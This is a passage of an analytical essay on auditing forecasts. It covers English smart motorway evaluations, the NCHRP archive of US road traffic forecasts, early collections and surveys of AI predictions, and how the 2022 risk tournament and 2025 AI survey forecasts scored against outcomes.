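In the M25 report's foreword, the agency explained that the 2008 financial crisis and slower population growth had left fewer drivers to benefit, and that traffic on some sections was slower than forecast. It added that the value over 60 years was still only a forecast, and that this value could improve with better technology and speed-limit settings. The recession is a fair excuse for the original forecast, but a weaker one for the decision to build. The crisis was four years old by the time the agency took its baseline counts on the M25, and the agency could have revised the forecast before construction.

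National Highways also urged caution because the ratings were based on ten-year-old projections and included the pandemic, according to Highways Magazine's *AA analysis suggests smart motorways missing targets*. The age of the projections is no defence, since the decision to build was based on them. The pandemic distorted some results, but not the M25's, because its traffic counts ended in 2019. It made some results look worse and others better. Transport Action Network's *Smart motorway POPE findings Feb 2026* (2026) points out that emptier roads have fewer collisions, which improves the safety results. The group, which campaigns against road building, added up the benefits in the reports and got about £2 billion, compared with nearly £10 billion predicted.

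*AA analysis of smart motorway reports 2026* (2026) called the programme a "catastrophic waste of time, money and effort" and described the reports' quiet release as an apparent attempt to "bury bad news". It noted that two schemes, the M25 one and a stretch of the M6, had the lowest rating, "very poor". The only scheme to beat expectations was a part of the M25 that the agency had widened while keeping the hard shoulder. The AA also objected that the reports measured safety in different ways. On one stretch of the M3, the number of people killed or seriously injured had risen by about a third. POPE mainly counts collisions that cause any injury, so a road can do well on that measure while serious injuries increase.

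The government described the results more favourably. Six days after publication, a minister, Baroness Blake, told the House of Lords that most of the schemes were "delivering economic benefits" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is consistent with ORR's count, because a scheme can produce some benefit and still fall well short of what was forecast in its appraisal.

### Who decides when to publish

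National Highways evaluated roads it had built itself and still rated two of them "very poor". People usually worry that a body will judge its own work too generously, but these evaluators work in a separate division from the staff who build roads. They also use a written method with public traffic and collision statistics, which leaves less room for generous ratings. Outsiders can't rule out softer judgements elsewhere, particularly in the 60-year projections, but the delayed reports are good evidence that the evaluators did not simply protect their employer.

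The interference affected the wording and the timing instead. The department sets road policy and funds the schemes, so it had its own reasons to dislike the findings, although Lightwood described its checks as independent. National Highways' *Our evaluations* page also describes POPE as independent. There is no direct evidence that ministers held the reports back because they were unfavourable. *Safety record of smart motorway schemes matters most* (Ames, 2026) calls the reports "suppressed", while ministers maintained that they were checking them. A publication deadline set before anyone knew the results would have avoided this dispute about the reason for the delay.

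The delay may have done less harm inside the agency, which told Hyperion that it passed lessons to its staff as soon as an evaluation was complete. MPs, drivers and people contesting new road schemes had to wait for publication. National Highways also withholds any evaluation that its own reviewers rate "red" for reliability. Withholding a single weak study is defensible, but readers of the published reports need to know how many evaluations are missing and which roads they covered.

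ORR had planned to monitor whether the reports came out on time. But the company's licence did not require it to publish them, and it had no formal deadline for doing so.

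## The American archive of road traffic forecasts

England's evaluators take their forecasts from appraisals that their own agency has kept. In the United States, each state has its own highway department, and few departments have saved their forecasts. Researchers led by Gregory Erhardt at the University of Kentucky therefore asked state agencies and earlier researchers for whatever records they still had. They obtained usable forecasts and traffic counts for 1,291 road projects in six states and four European countries, the largest known collection of its kind. Their findings appeared in 2020 as NCHRP Report 934, the same report that found only three recurring programmes of forecast review. *Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts* (Hoque, 2022), by a member of the team, extended the analysis, part of which had appeared as a paper in 2021.

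Traffic averaged 5.6% below forecast, a much smaller shortfall than on toll roads or railways. But roads that opened before 2003 generally carried more traffic than forecast, and later ones carried less. An agency that raised its forecasts to correct for the earlier error would have made the later error worse.

### What the agencies had kept

The researchers gathered records of 2,611 projects. Some of the roads had not opened yet. The National Academies, which publish NCHRP's reports, say incomplete information ruled out more than 1,000 projects.

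One agency, which the researchers call Agency E, had recorded nearly every forecast since the early 2000s. It supplied 562 of the 1,291 projects, or 44%. Its staff also handed over about two dozen boxes of paper records, because managers had told them to clean out their office. Even this agency had not recorded how it made its forecasts, so researchers can use its archive to measure how accurate they were but not to tell which methods worked best.

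For 488 projects, or 38%, the researchers could not confirm when the road opened. They assumed that small projects finished within a year of the planned date and that major construction took two years longer. If a road opened later than that, they may have scored its forecast against traffic from before the work was finished.

The surviving records are not a random sample either. Older records mostly describe major investments, because agencies seldom kept files on minor work for decades. Recent ones include many routine jobs, and at least 618 of the 1,291 projects only repaved a road. Forecasts for repaving missed by 14.5% on average, compared with 20.2% for projects that added capacity, so a growing share of routine work would lower the average error even if forecasters had not become more skilled.

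### A small bias and a wide spread

The average absolute error was 17.3%. Traffic on 90% of the projects was between 38% below and 37% above forecast. A planner who corrected every forecast for the 5.6% average shortfall would therefore still face most of the uncertainty.

These figures depend on what counts as one forecast. A project often covers several stretches of road, each with its own forecast, and the researchers averaged these for each project. When they scored the 3,912 stretches separately, the average difference changed from −5.6% to +0.65% and the average size of the error rose from 17% to 25%, according to the National Academies. Traffic counts are also imperfect. Almost half of the project forecasts missed by less than the error that engineers expect in a count, so auditors can't judge the accuracy of those forecasts with much precision.

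Forecasts for free roads lack the large overestimates found for railways and toll roads. NCHRP suggests one reason is that governments tend to fund free roads whatever the forecast, so the selection effect is weaker.

The archive also allows a rough comparison of travel models with a simple baseline. Regional travel models, which estimate trips from data such as population and land use, missed by 16.9% on average. Forecasts that extended the trend in past traffic counts missed by 22.2%. This suggests the models have some skill, but forecasters may have used the two methods on different kinds of projects. The National Academies recommend a fairer test, in which both methods forecast the same roads. An older British study of 44 projects, which NCHRP cites, found no evidence that sophisticated methods beat simple ones.

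### A bias that changed direction

Hoque grouped the projects by when they opened:

| Year of opening | Projects | Average difference from forecast | Average size of error, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 77 | +8.4% | 28.9% |
| 1991–2002 | 49 | +26.3% | 33.9% |
| 2003–2007 | 168 | −2.3% | 16.5% |
| 2008–2014 | 879 | −8.2% | 15.5% |
| After 2014 | 118 | −13.4% | 17.0% |

Suppose an agency had studied the 126 older projects in 2003. Their traffic averaged 15% above forecast, so the agency might have raised all its future forecasts by 15%. Traffic on the later roads averaged 8% below the original forecasts and would have averaged 20% below the raised ones.

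The reversal roughly follows changes in driving per person. Driving per person in the United States grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, levelled off and fell in the 2000s, and began to recover in about 2013. Traffic ran above forecast while driving per person was growing and below forecast after it peaked, so forecasters apparently failed to predict both the growth and its end. The National Academies link the earlier growth to rising car ownership and to more women taking jobs, two trends that had largely ended by the 2000s.

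The 2008 recession made the later shortfall larger. The researchers estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year lowers traffic by about 3% compared with the forecast. If unemployment rises from 4.5% to 9.5%, they would expect 15% less traffic. Forecasters seemed to assume the economy would stay as it was when they made their forecasts.

Hoque used the 3% estimate to work out how much traffic the roads would have carried without the recession. Average traffic on roads opened in 2008–2014 went from 8.2% below forecast to 1.9% above it, and the average for all projects went from 5.6% below to 1.3% above. The adjustment removed most of the bias, but the average size of the error stayed at 17.3%. The 3% estimate came from the same database, so this is not an independent test.

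The recession can't be the whole explanation, since the largest shortfall is for roads that opened after 2014. Hoque found that the reversal remained after adjusting for unemployment. Hoque also found it among projects that added capacity, so the growing share of repaving does not fully explain it.

Two weaknesses in the data make the size of the reversal uncertain. Only 10% of the projects opened before 2003, as McCahill noted in *How reliable are traffic forecasts?* (2019). The results also vary by place. Traffic averaged 15.6% above forecast on the 113 European projects and 11.7% above at one American agency with 99 projects, but 9% to 11% below at the three largest agencies. If the older roads came mainly from Europe and that one agency, part of the apparent change over time is a difference between places. England's evaluations give some reassurance, because forecasts from the early 1990s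 were too low there as well, and later ones were mostly too high.

Large samples protect against this problem less than they seem to. The 879 roads that opened between 2008 and 2014 all did so during or soon after the same recession, so they are good evidence of how individual forecasts vary but much weaker evidence of the average error in the next decade.

### From past errors to a range

NCHRP recommends that forecasters give a range based on past errors instead of a single number. The method, quantile regression, starts from a chart of past forecasts against actual traffic. An analyst fits one line with 5% of the projects below it and another with 95% below it. For a new forecast, the range between the two lines should contain the actual traffic 90% of the time. This is a form of reference class forecasting, with adjustments for the type of road and the forecasting method.

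In Hoque's example, a forecaster in 2019 uses a travel model to predict that an existing arterial, a main road below motorway standard, will carry 30,000 vehicles a day in five years' time. Unemployment is 4%. The forecaster adds up the adjustments in each column, multiplies the forecast by the total and then adds a constant:

| | Low end (5%) | Middle (50%) | High end (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting multiplier | 0.705 | 0.891 | 1.254 |
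| Five years ahead | +0.029 | +0.038 | +0.098 |
| Unemployment of 4% | −0.023 | +0.007 | +0.040 |
| Travel model used | +0.068 | −0.008 | −0.101 |
| Arterial road | −0.150 | −0.062 | −0.116 |
| Total multiplier | 0.629 | 0.866 | 1.175 |
| Constant, in vehicles | −182 | +256 | +977 |
| Vehicles a day | 18,700 | 26,200 | 36,200 |

The forecast of 30,000 becomes a range of about 19,000 to 36,000. (Hoque's concluding chapter gives the upper end as 41,000, which does not match the equations.) If the forecaster had extrapolated from earlier traffic counts instead of using a model, the range would be about 17,000 to 39,000.

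The middle estimate is 13% below the original forecast, a correction for bias based on a sample in which two thirds of the roads opened between 2008 and 2014. If this road's traffic differed from its forecast by the same percentage as the average road opened in 1991–2002, it would carry about 38,000 vehicles a day, which is outside the range. Only counts from new roads can show whether such ranges contain 90% of outcomes. NCHRP treats its equations as a default and advises agencies to replace them with ones based on their own records.

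NCHRP also expects ranges to protect forecasters, because people will regard a forecast as accurate if the traffic count falls inside its range. This is fairer than blaming forecasters for small misses, but it rewards them for giving ranges that are too wide, so auditors should check the ranges' width as well as their calibration.

### Whether the error would have changed the decision

A 30% error may not matter on a quiet road that needs two lanes either way. Highway engineers therefore use a "half-lane" test to check whether the error was large enough to change the number of lanes needed. For each of the 3,912 stretches, the researchers calculated how many lanes the forecast and actual traffic would need for the same standard of traffic flow. 36 stretches needed an extra lane, and 158 needed fewer lanes than forecast. The forecast gave the right number of lanes for the other 95%.

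This result is less impressive than it sounds. Nearly half of the projects were repaving jobs, where the number of lanes was probably not in question. The test also leaves out the decision whether to build anything at all, which forecasts help agencies make. Other researchers examined five investment decisions and found that the forecast error was large enough to have changed four of them. In one case, an error of 12% could have changed the decision, and the actual error was 38%.

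Planners can ask the same question before they build. Suppose the agency in the 30,000-vehicle example would widen the road only if it expected more than 40,000 vehicles a day. The whole range is below that threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold were 25,000, the range would straddle it, and the agency would have reason to study the forecast further or choose a less risky option. To apply this test later, an auditor needs a record of the threshold as well as the forecast.

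### Advice on archiving

The researchers also examined six projects in depth to find out why their forecasts were wrong. Forecasters had overestimated traffic or revenue for all six. Traffic in new parts of Boston's Central Artery tunnel was 16% below forecast, and correcting the assumptions about employment, population and fuel prices reduced the gap to 10%. For a bypass in Cynthiana, Kentucky, corrected assumptions reduced the gap from 27% to 8%, mainly because forecasters had expected too much traffic from outside the area. A bridge in Palm City, Florida, carried 60% less traffic than forecast, and corrected assumptions explained almost none of the gap.

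According to the National Academies, correcting the assumptions removed most of the error in four of the five cases where the researchers could measure it, but their table of results supports this only for the Kentucky bypass. The cause of an error is hard to find without the original model, but old models may be more useful than people expect. Colleagues doubted that the researchers could still run them, but the researchers ran all three that agencies had saved, including some more than 15 years old.

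The National Academies propose three levels of archiving, so that agencies need not save everything about every road:

| Level | Forecasts it covers | What the agency keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | All | The forecast, its date and method, the planned and actual opening years, and later traffic counts |
| Silver | Larger or unusual projects, and a sample of typical ones | Also the assumptions, such as population and fuel prices, and a plan for collecting data after opening |
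| Gold | Unique or innovative projects, and a sample of typical ones | Also the model and its inputs, so that an analyst can run the forecast again |

Basic records take up little space. The researchers' whole database, covering more than 16,000 stretches of road, needed less than 50 megabytes. They put it online for anyone to use and hoped agencies would add to it, making it what NCHRP calls a "living resource". Free software called *forecastcards* gives agencies a common format for their records and checks new entries for mistakes.

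There is little evidence that agencies have followed the advice. Ohio, Wisconsin and two Florida districts had such archives, but started them before the report came out. The National Academies wrote in 2020 that archiving "remains rare", though several agencies had begun in recent years. Two years later, Hoque found that most traffic forecasts were still single numbers. The advice is voluntary, whereas sponsors of large federally funded transit projects must preserve their forecasts as a condition of the grant.

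## Early audits of AI predictions and surveys of AI researchers

A road auditor can count vehicles once the road is open. The first people to audit AI forecasts could study patterns in the forecasts they collected but could barely test their accuracy, because most of these gave a date for human-level AI, which had not arrived. In later surveys, AI researchers also gave forecasts for narrower achievements, such as writing a school essay or solving a famous mathematical problem, and AI has now reached some of these.

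### The 2012 collection of dated predictions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned two researchers to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the year with a 50% chance if the predictor named one and the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Armstrong did not adjust the dates of predictions about machines slightly below human level or far above it. Vague statements needed more judgement. In *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released the data, Armstrong asks whether "within thirty years" is a range or an end date. For a prediction made in 2000, the first reading gives 2015 and the second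 gives 2030.

The predicted date was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions that the analysis attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts (39%). One popular explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work look relevant but is too distant for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

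Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed a similar pattern to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. That is weak evidence, because no prediction in the collection could have succeeded by 2012. A prediction made in 1990 for 2010 had failed, while one made that year for 2040 was still open.

### Challenges to the collection

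The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, found that the column used to separate the two groups recorded how people had reached their predictions, not who they were (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace 2016). "Expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, which Grace could spot because they had published their data.

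Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. The first row covers researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
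| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they appear to differ. Predicted dates also cluster less strongly around two decades ahead than in the original analysis, where 36% of all predictions fell within a ten-year bracket. The same share now spans 16 years.

As its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes, AI Impacts also removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person and surveys that the collection had counted as single predictions, and added a few missing predictions. This left 65 predictions, and the median date stayed at 2030.

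Most people in the collection were there because they had chosen to announce a date, and cleaning the data could not fix that. All six public predictions from before 1980 were that AI would arrive within 30 years, but AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that respondents to a larger survey from the period were less optimistic. That survey was probably the poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Fewer than one in five of them expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, according to figures reproduced in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

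For later predictions, AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates the resulting error at less than a decade. This selection effect resembles the one in toll-road bidding, except that forecasts with early dates attract attention rather than win a contract.

### The 2014 review of famous predictions

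*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known works, two of which show how poorly credentials can predict accuracy. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, proposed that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Armstrong and his colleagues thought the organisers' estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available, but it was badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the field's optimism would fade, but wrongly suggested that digital computers were near their limits.

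Two of the other works, by the philosopher John Searle and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, contained arguments rather than dated forecasts. The reviewers had to extract testable claims from them, including some that Searle or Omohundro might not have accepted. This can clarify an argument, but it is unsuitable for scoring because it gives the judge too much freedom.

The review's test of Kurzweil was much closer to a forecast audit. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had made many predictions for 2009. The reviewers split them into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

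| Verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 11% |

The first two rows add up to 42%. Assessments that Kurzweil had commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) in one case and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. A forecaster's own scoring can evidently differ greatly from outsiders' scoring of the same book.

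Armstrong and colleagues called 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They had no baseline, so this judgement was subjective, as they acknowledged. Nobody had asked other informed people in 1999 to judge the same statements, so we can't tell from the result how much Kurzweil knew that others didn't.

### What AI researchers expected

A survey reduces the bias towards people who like to announce dates, because the organisers choose whom to ask. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom invited 549 experts from four groups to take part in a survey, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist by 2040.

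Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, set a higher standard by asking when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2016 they invited researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two repeats of the survey, in 2022 and 2023, with response rates of 17% and 15%.

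Some respondents received a different question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Each person gave three combinations of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
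| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year between the first and second surveys and by 13 years between the second and third, which were 14 months apart. ChatGPT came out during those 14 months. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences and a journal, but this does not explain the shift, because researchers from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as the full sample.

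Opinion has not always moved in that direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. Because the same people were surveyed again, the change shows that individuals changed their minds, not just that different people replied. Some later expert panels also return to the same people.

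None of these 50% dates has arrived, so an auditor cannot yet tell whether they were too early or too late. Respondents to the 2016 survey also gave a 10% chance that machines would surpass people at every task by 2025. That did not happen, but an auditor can learn little about the respondents' skill from a single 10% forecast.

### Decades of difference from wording

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger than any change between the surveys. It is also hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

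In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a later date, but the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but point out that the occupations question came after several about particular jobs, including one that asked respondents to name a job machines would take over last. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have led respondents to give later dates. The tasks question was also the only one with the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

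A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and supplied the years, for example the number of years until a 50% chance. The other half were given years and supplied the probabilities. In 2023, answers to the first version implied a 50% chance of machines surpassing people at all tasks within 17 years (by 2040), while answers to the second implied 34 years (by 2057), though both groups were asked about the same belief. The published estimate of 2047 combines both.

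Wording matters less when measuring how forecasts change over time, provided it stays the same. The 2023 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2022 respondents did to the same questions, so the shift was probably real even if neither date is reliable. An auditor who wants to score the dates themselves has to decide in advance which wording to use. Otherwise a critic could choose the 2116 forecast to show that researchers failed to foresee progress, and a defender could choose the 2040 forecast.

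### Milestones that AI has reached

Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The surveys' questions about narrower milestones can supply some. Respondents in 2016 considered 32 such milestones and gave 20 at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Grace and colleagues wrote at the time that these milestones would provide evidence about the experts' reliability.

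The later surveys defined a milestone as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore shows that a milestone is feasible, but may come long after it became feasible. A milestone that nobody has demonstrated may also be feasible, because nobody may have tried to achieve it.

The table compares eight milestones with the position in December 2026. The dates are those by which respondents gave at least a 50% chance.

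| Milestone | Survey and forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 survey: 2024 | Probably reached, date unclear |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2016 survey: 2026 | Reached, probably by 2023 |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 survey: by 2028 | Reached |
| Download and improve an open language model | 2023 survey: by 2028 | Reached |
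| Imitate a particular artist's new song | 2023 survey: by 2028 | Depends on a listening test |
| Write a story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2016 survey: 2049 | Ambiguous |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 survey: before 2047 | Partly reached |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2023 survey: after 2047 | Reached |

The website and language model milestones are fairly easy to judge. The site either processes a payment or doesn't, and the improved model has to score better on a benchmark chosen beforehand. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so both milestones arrived before 2028. Their early arrival is compatible with good forecasting, since respondents had given them at least an even chance of arriving by 2028, not specifically in that year.

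The date for the school essay milestone is less clear because the essay also had to "pass plagiarism detectors". In 2016 that meant software that checks for copied text. Schools have since bought software that checks for AI writing, and an essay might pass one kind and fail the other. By the 2016 meaning, chatbots reached the milestone about three years before the forecast date. The translation question covered "most types of text" and most popular languages but didn't name a test, so two auditors could defend dates several years apart.

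Creative milestones are even harder to score. The song has to fool experienced listeners, so scoring it requires a blind test with a set number of them. The story only has to be "good enough" for the bestseller list, but sales depend on marketing and the author's name as well as the writing. Sources also disagree about the original forecast for the story. Grace and colleagues reported 2049, but Zhang and colleagues later gave the 2016 figure as 2059. Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' own 2019 survey predicted 2034.

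Results from 2026 settle the milestone for unsolved mathematical problems, which required AI to solve one from a list such as the Millennium Prize problems without further human input. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict, because solving it depended on new insight.

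Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) better matches the condition about human input, because an internal Anthropic model found the core algorithm without any. The paper refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time computers need to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem only after 2047. That is later than the date they gave for machines doing every task better than people, which makes little sense if mathematics is one of the tasks.

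The milestone for publishable theorems requires AI to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to think of them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. This suggests that AI now proves important theorems routinely, but the count does not show how often it worked without human guidance. It also does not show whether AI can think of worthwhile theorems itself, because people posed these problems.

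The surveys are a poor guide to what AI has already achieved. The organisers kept asking about every old milestone, whether or not they thought AI had reached it, and respondents could only give future dates. Grace and colleagues compared 18 milestones with the 2016 survey, and 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Researchers may have become more cautious about some of them, but if people in 2016 expected a milestone by 2020, respondents in 2023 had to give a later date even if AI had already reached it.

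### Why early arrivals mislead

Several of the milestones that AI has reached came earlier than researchers forecast. Researchers may be too slow to expect progress, but looking only at milestones already reached would tend to lead to that conclusion even if their forecasts had no bias.

Suppose that in 2020 forecasters expected six achievements in 2030. Three will come early and three late, by the same amounts:

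| Achievement | Forecast | Arrival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2022 | 8 years early |
| B | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years early |
| C | 2030 | 2028 | 2 years early |
| D | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years late |
| E | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years late |
| F | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years late |

The average error is zero. But an auditor at the end of 2026 can see only A and B, which came 6.5 years early on average. By the end of 2033 the auditor can see four achievements, which came 3.25 years early on average. The apparent bias disappears only when F is achieved in 2038.

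The 2012 collection had the opposite problem. Only 15 of its predictions had been resolved, and all 15 were wrong because they dated human-level AI too early. Predictions of later dates could not yet be proved wrong.

The mathematical problem illustrates the distortion. A milestone that researchers expected after 2047 can appear on a list of achievements in 2026 only if it came more than 20 years early. The error is real and large, but it is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts were for the other 38 tasks in the 2023 survey. The mathematical results of 2026 also came close together, like the openings of hundreds of roads during the same recession, so they are not independent tests of the forecasts.

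A fair audit sets a date and scores every milestone, including those that AI has not reached. In the invented example, suppose the forecasters had given each milestone a one-in-three chance of being reached by the end of 2026. Two of the six were reached by then, which matches that probability, so the forecasts would have been well calibrated.

The 2016 survey allows the same test, because half of its questions asked for the probability of each milestone within ten years. If those probabilities averaged 50%, for example, about 16 of the 32 milestones should have been feasible by mid-2026. An auditor could also calculate a Brier score for each respondent. The hard part would be judging whether all 32 milestones had been reached, including folding laundry as fast as a shop worker and assembling any Lego set. For milestones with ambiguous wording, the auditor could calculate the scores twice,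 first counting them as reached and then as not, to show how much those judgments affect the scores.

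## Two scored exercises: the 2022 risk tournament and the 2025 AI survey

The surveys of AI researchers mostly produced dates that are still decades away. Two other exercises included questions that could be scored within a few years, and their organisers have published the results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) or experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, later collected forecasts from 421 people of where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

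The tournament participants greatly underestimated progress on AI tests over three years. The AI Digest's respondents came close on most tests over one year, but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. We can't tell from accuracy in either exercise whose views about the more distant future deserved more trust.

### The 2022 tournament

The participants answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 questions. Four of them concerned tests of AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred:

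| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad forecasts, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84 on the Brier scale (the squared gap between probability and result). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

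This comparison is harsh, because participants had forecast the year of the first gold medal, and 2025 is the year scored only because the medal came then. An auditor could also score their forecasts for the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, when the correct answer was still no. The superforecasters can't have put the chance of a gold medal by either date above 2.3%, nor the experts above 8.6%, so both groups would score almost zero. Averaged over the three years, the scores are about 0.32 for the superforecasters and 0.28 for the experts, so the experts still do better, but by much less.

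If forecasters are well calibrated, AI's actual test score will land in the upper half of their expected range about half the time, so on average they will have given about a 50% chance to a score at least that high. Both groups' averages are far below 50%, so both underestimated how well AI would do. But the four questions covered the same technology over the same three years, so they are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to four.

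Sarma and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. He found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields,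 which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may therefore have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect progress in their own subject.

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups did better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

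Individuals failed to beat "no change" and "the trend continues" partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. "No change" would have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply. It did well overall mainly because few of the 38 questions were about AI.

Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. A median works because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It can't correct a mistake that most people share, as with the low Olympiad probabilities, which were already group figures.

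### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest found its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. It analysed the answers with Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nearly three quarters of the respondents said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had put the chance of this happening by 2047 at 50%.

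The table compares the median forecasts with the results. Where there are two starting figures, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while people were still answering the survey.

| Measure | Starting level | Forecast | Outcome | Percent difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −8% |
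| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +32% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +21% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +2% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +90% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | −69% |

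These medians beat a forecast of "no change" on six of the seven measures, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where they missed by 7 percentage points and "no change" (the o3 score) would have missed by 9. On the seventh measure, public concern, "no change" would have been much closer.

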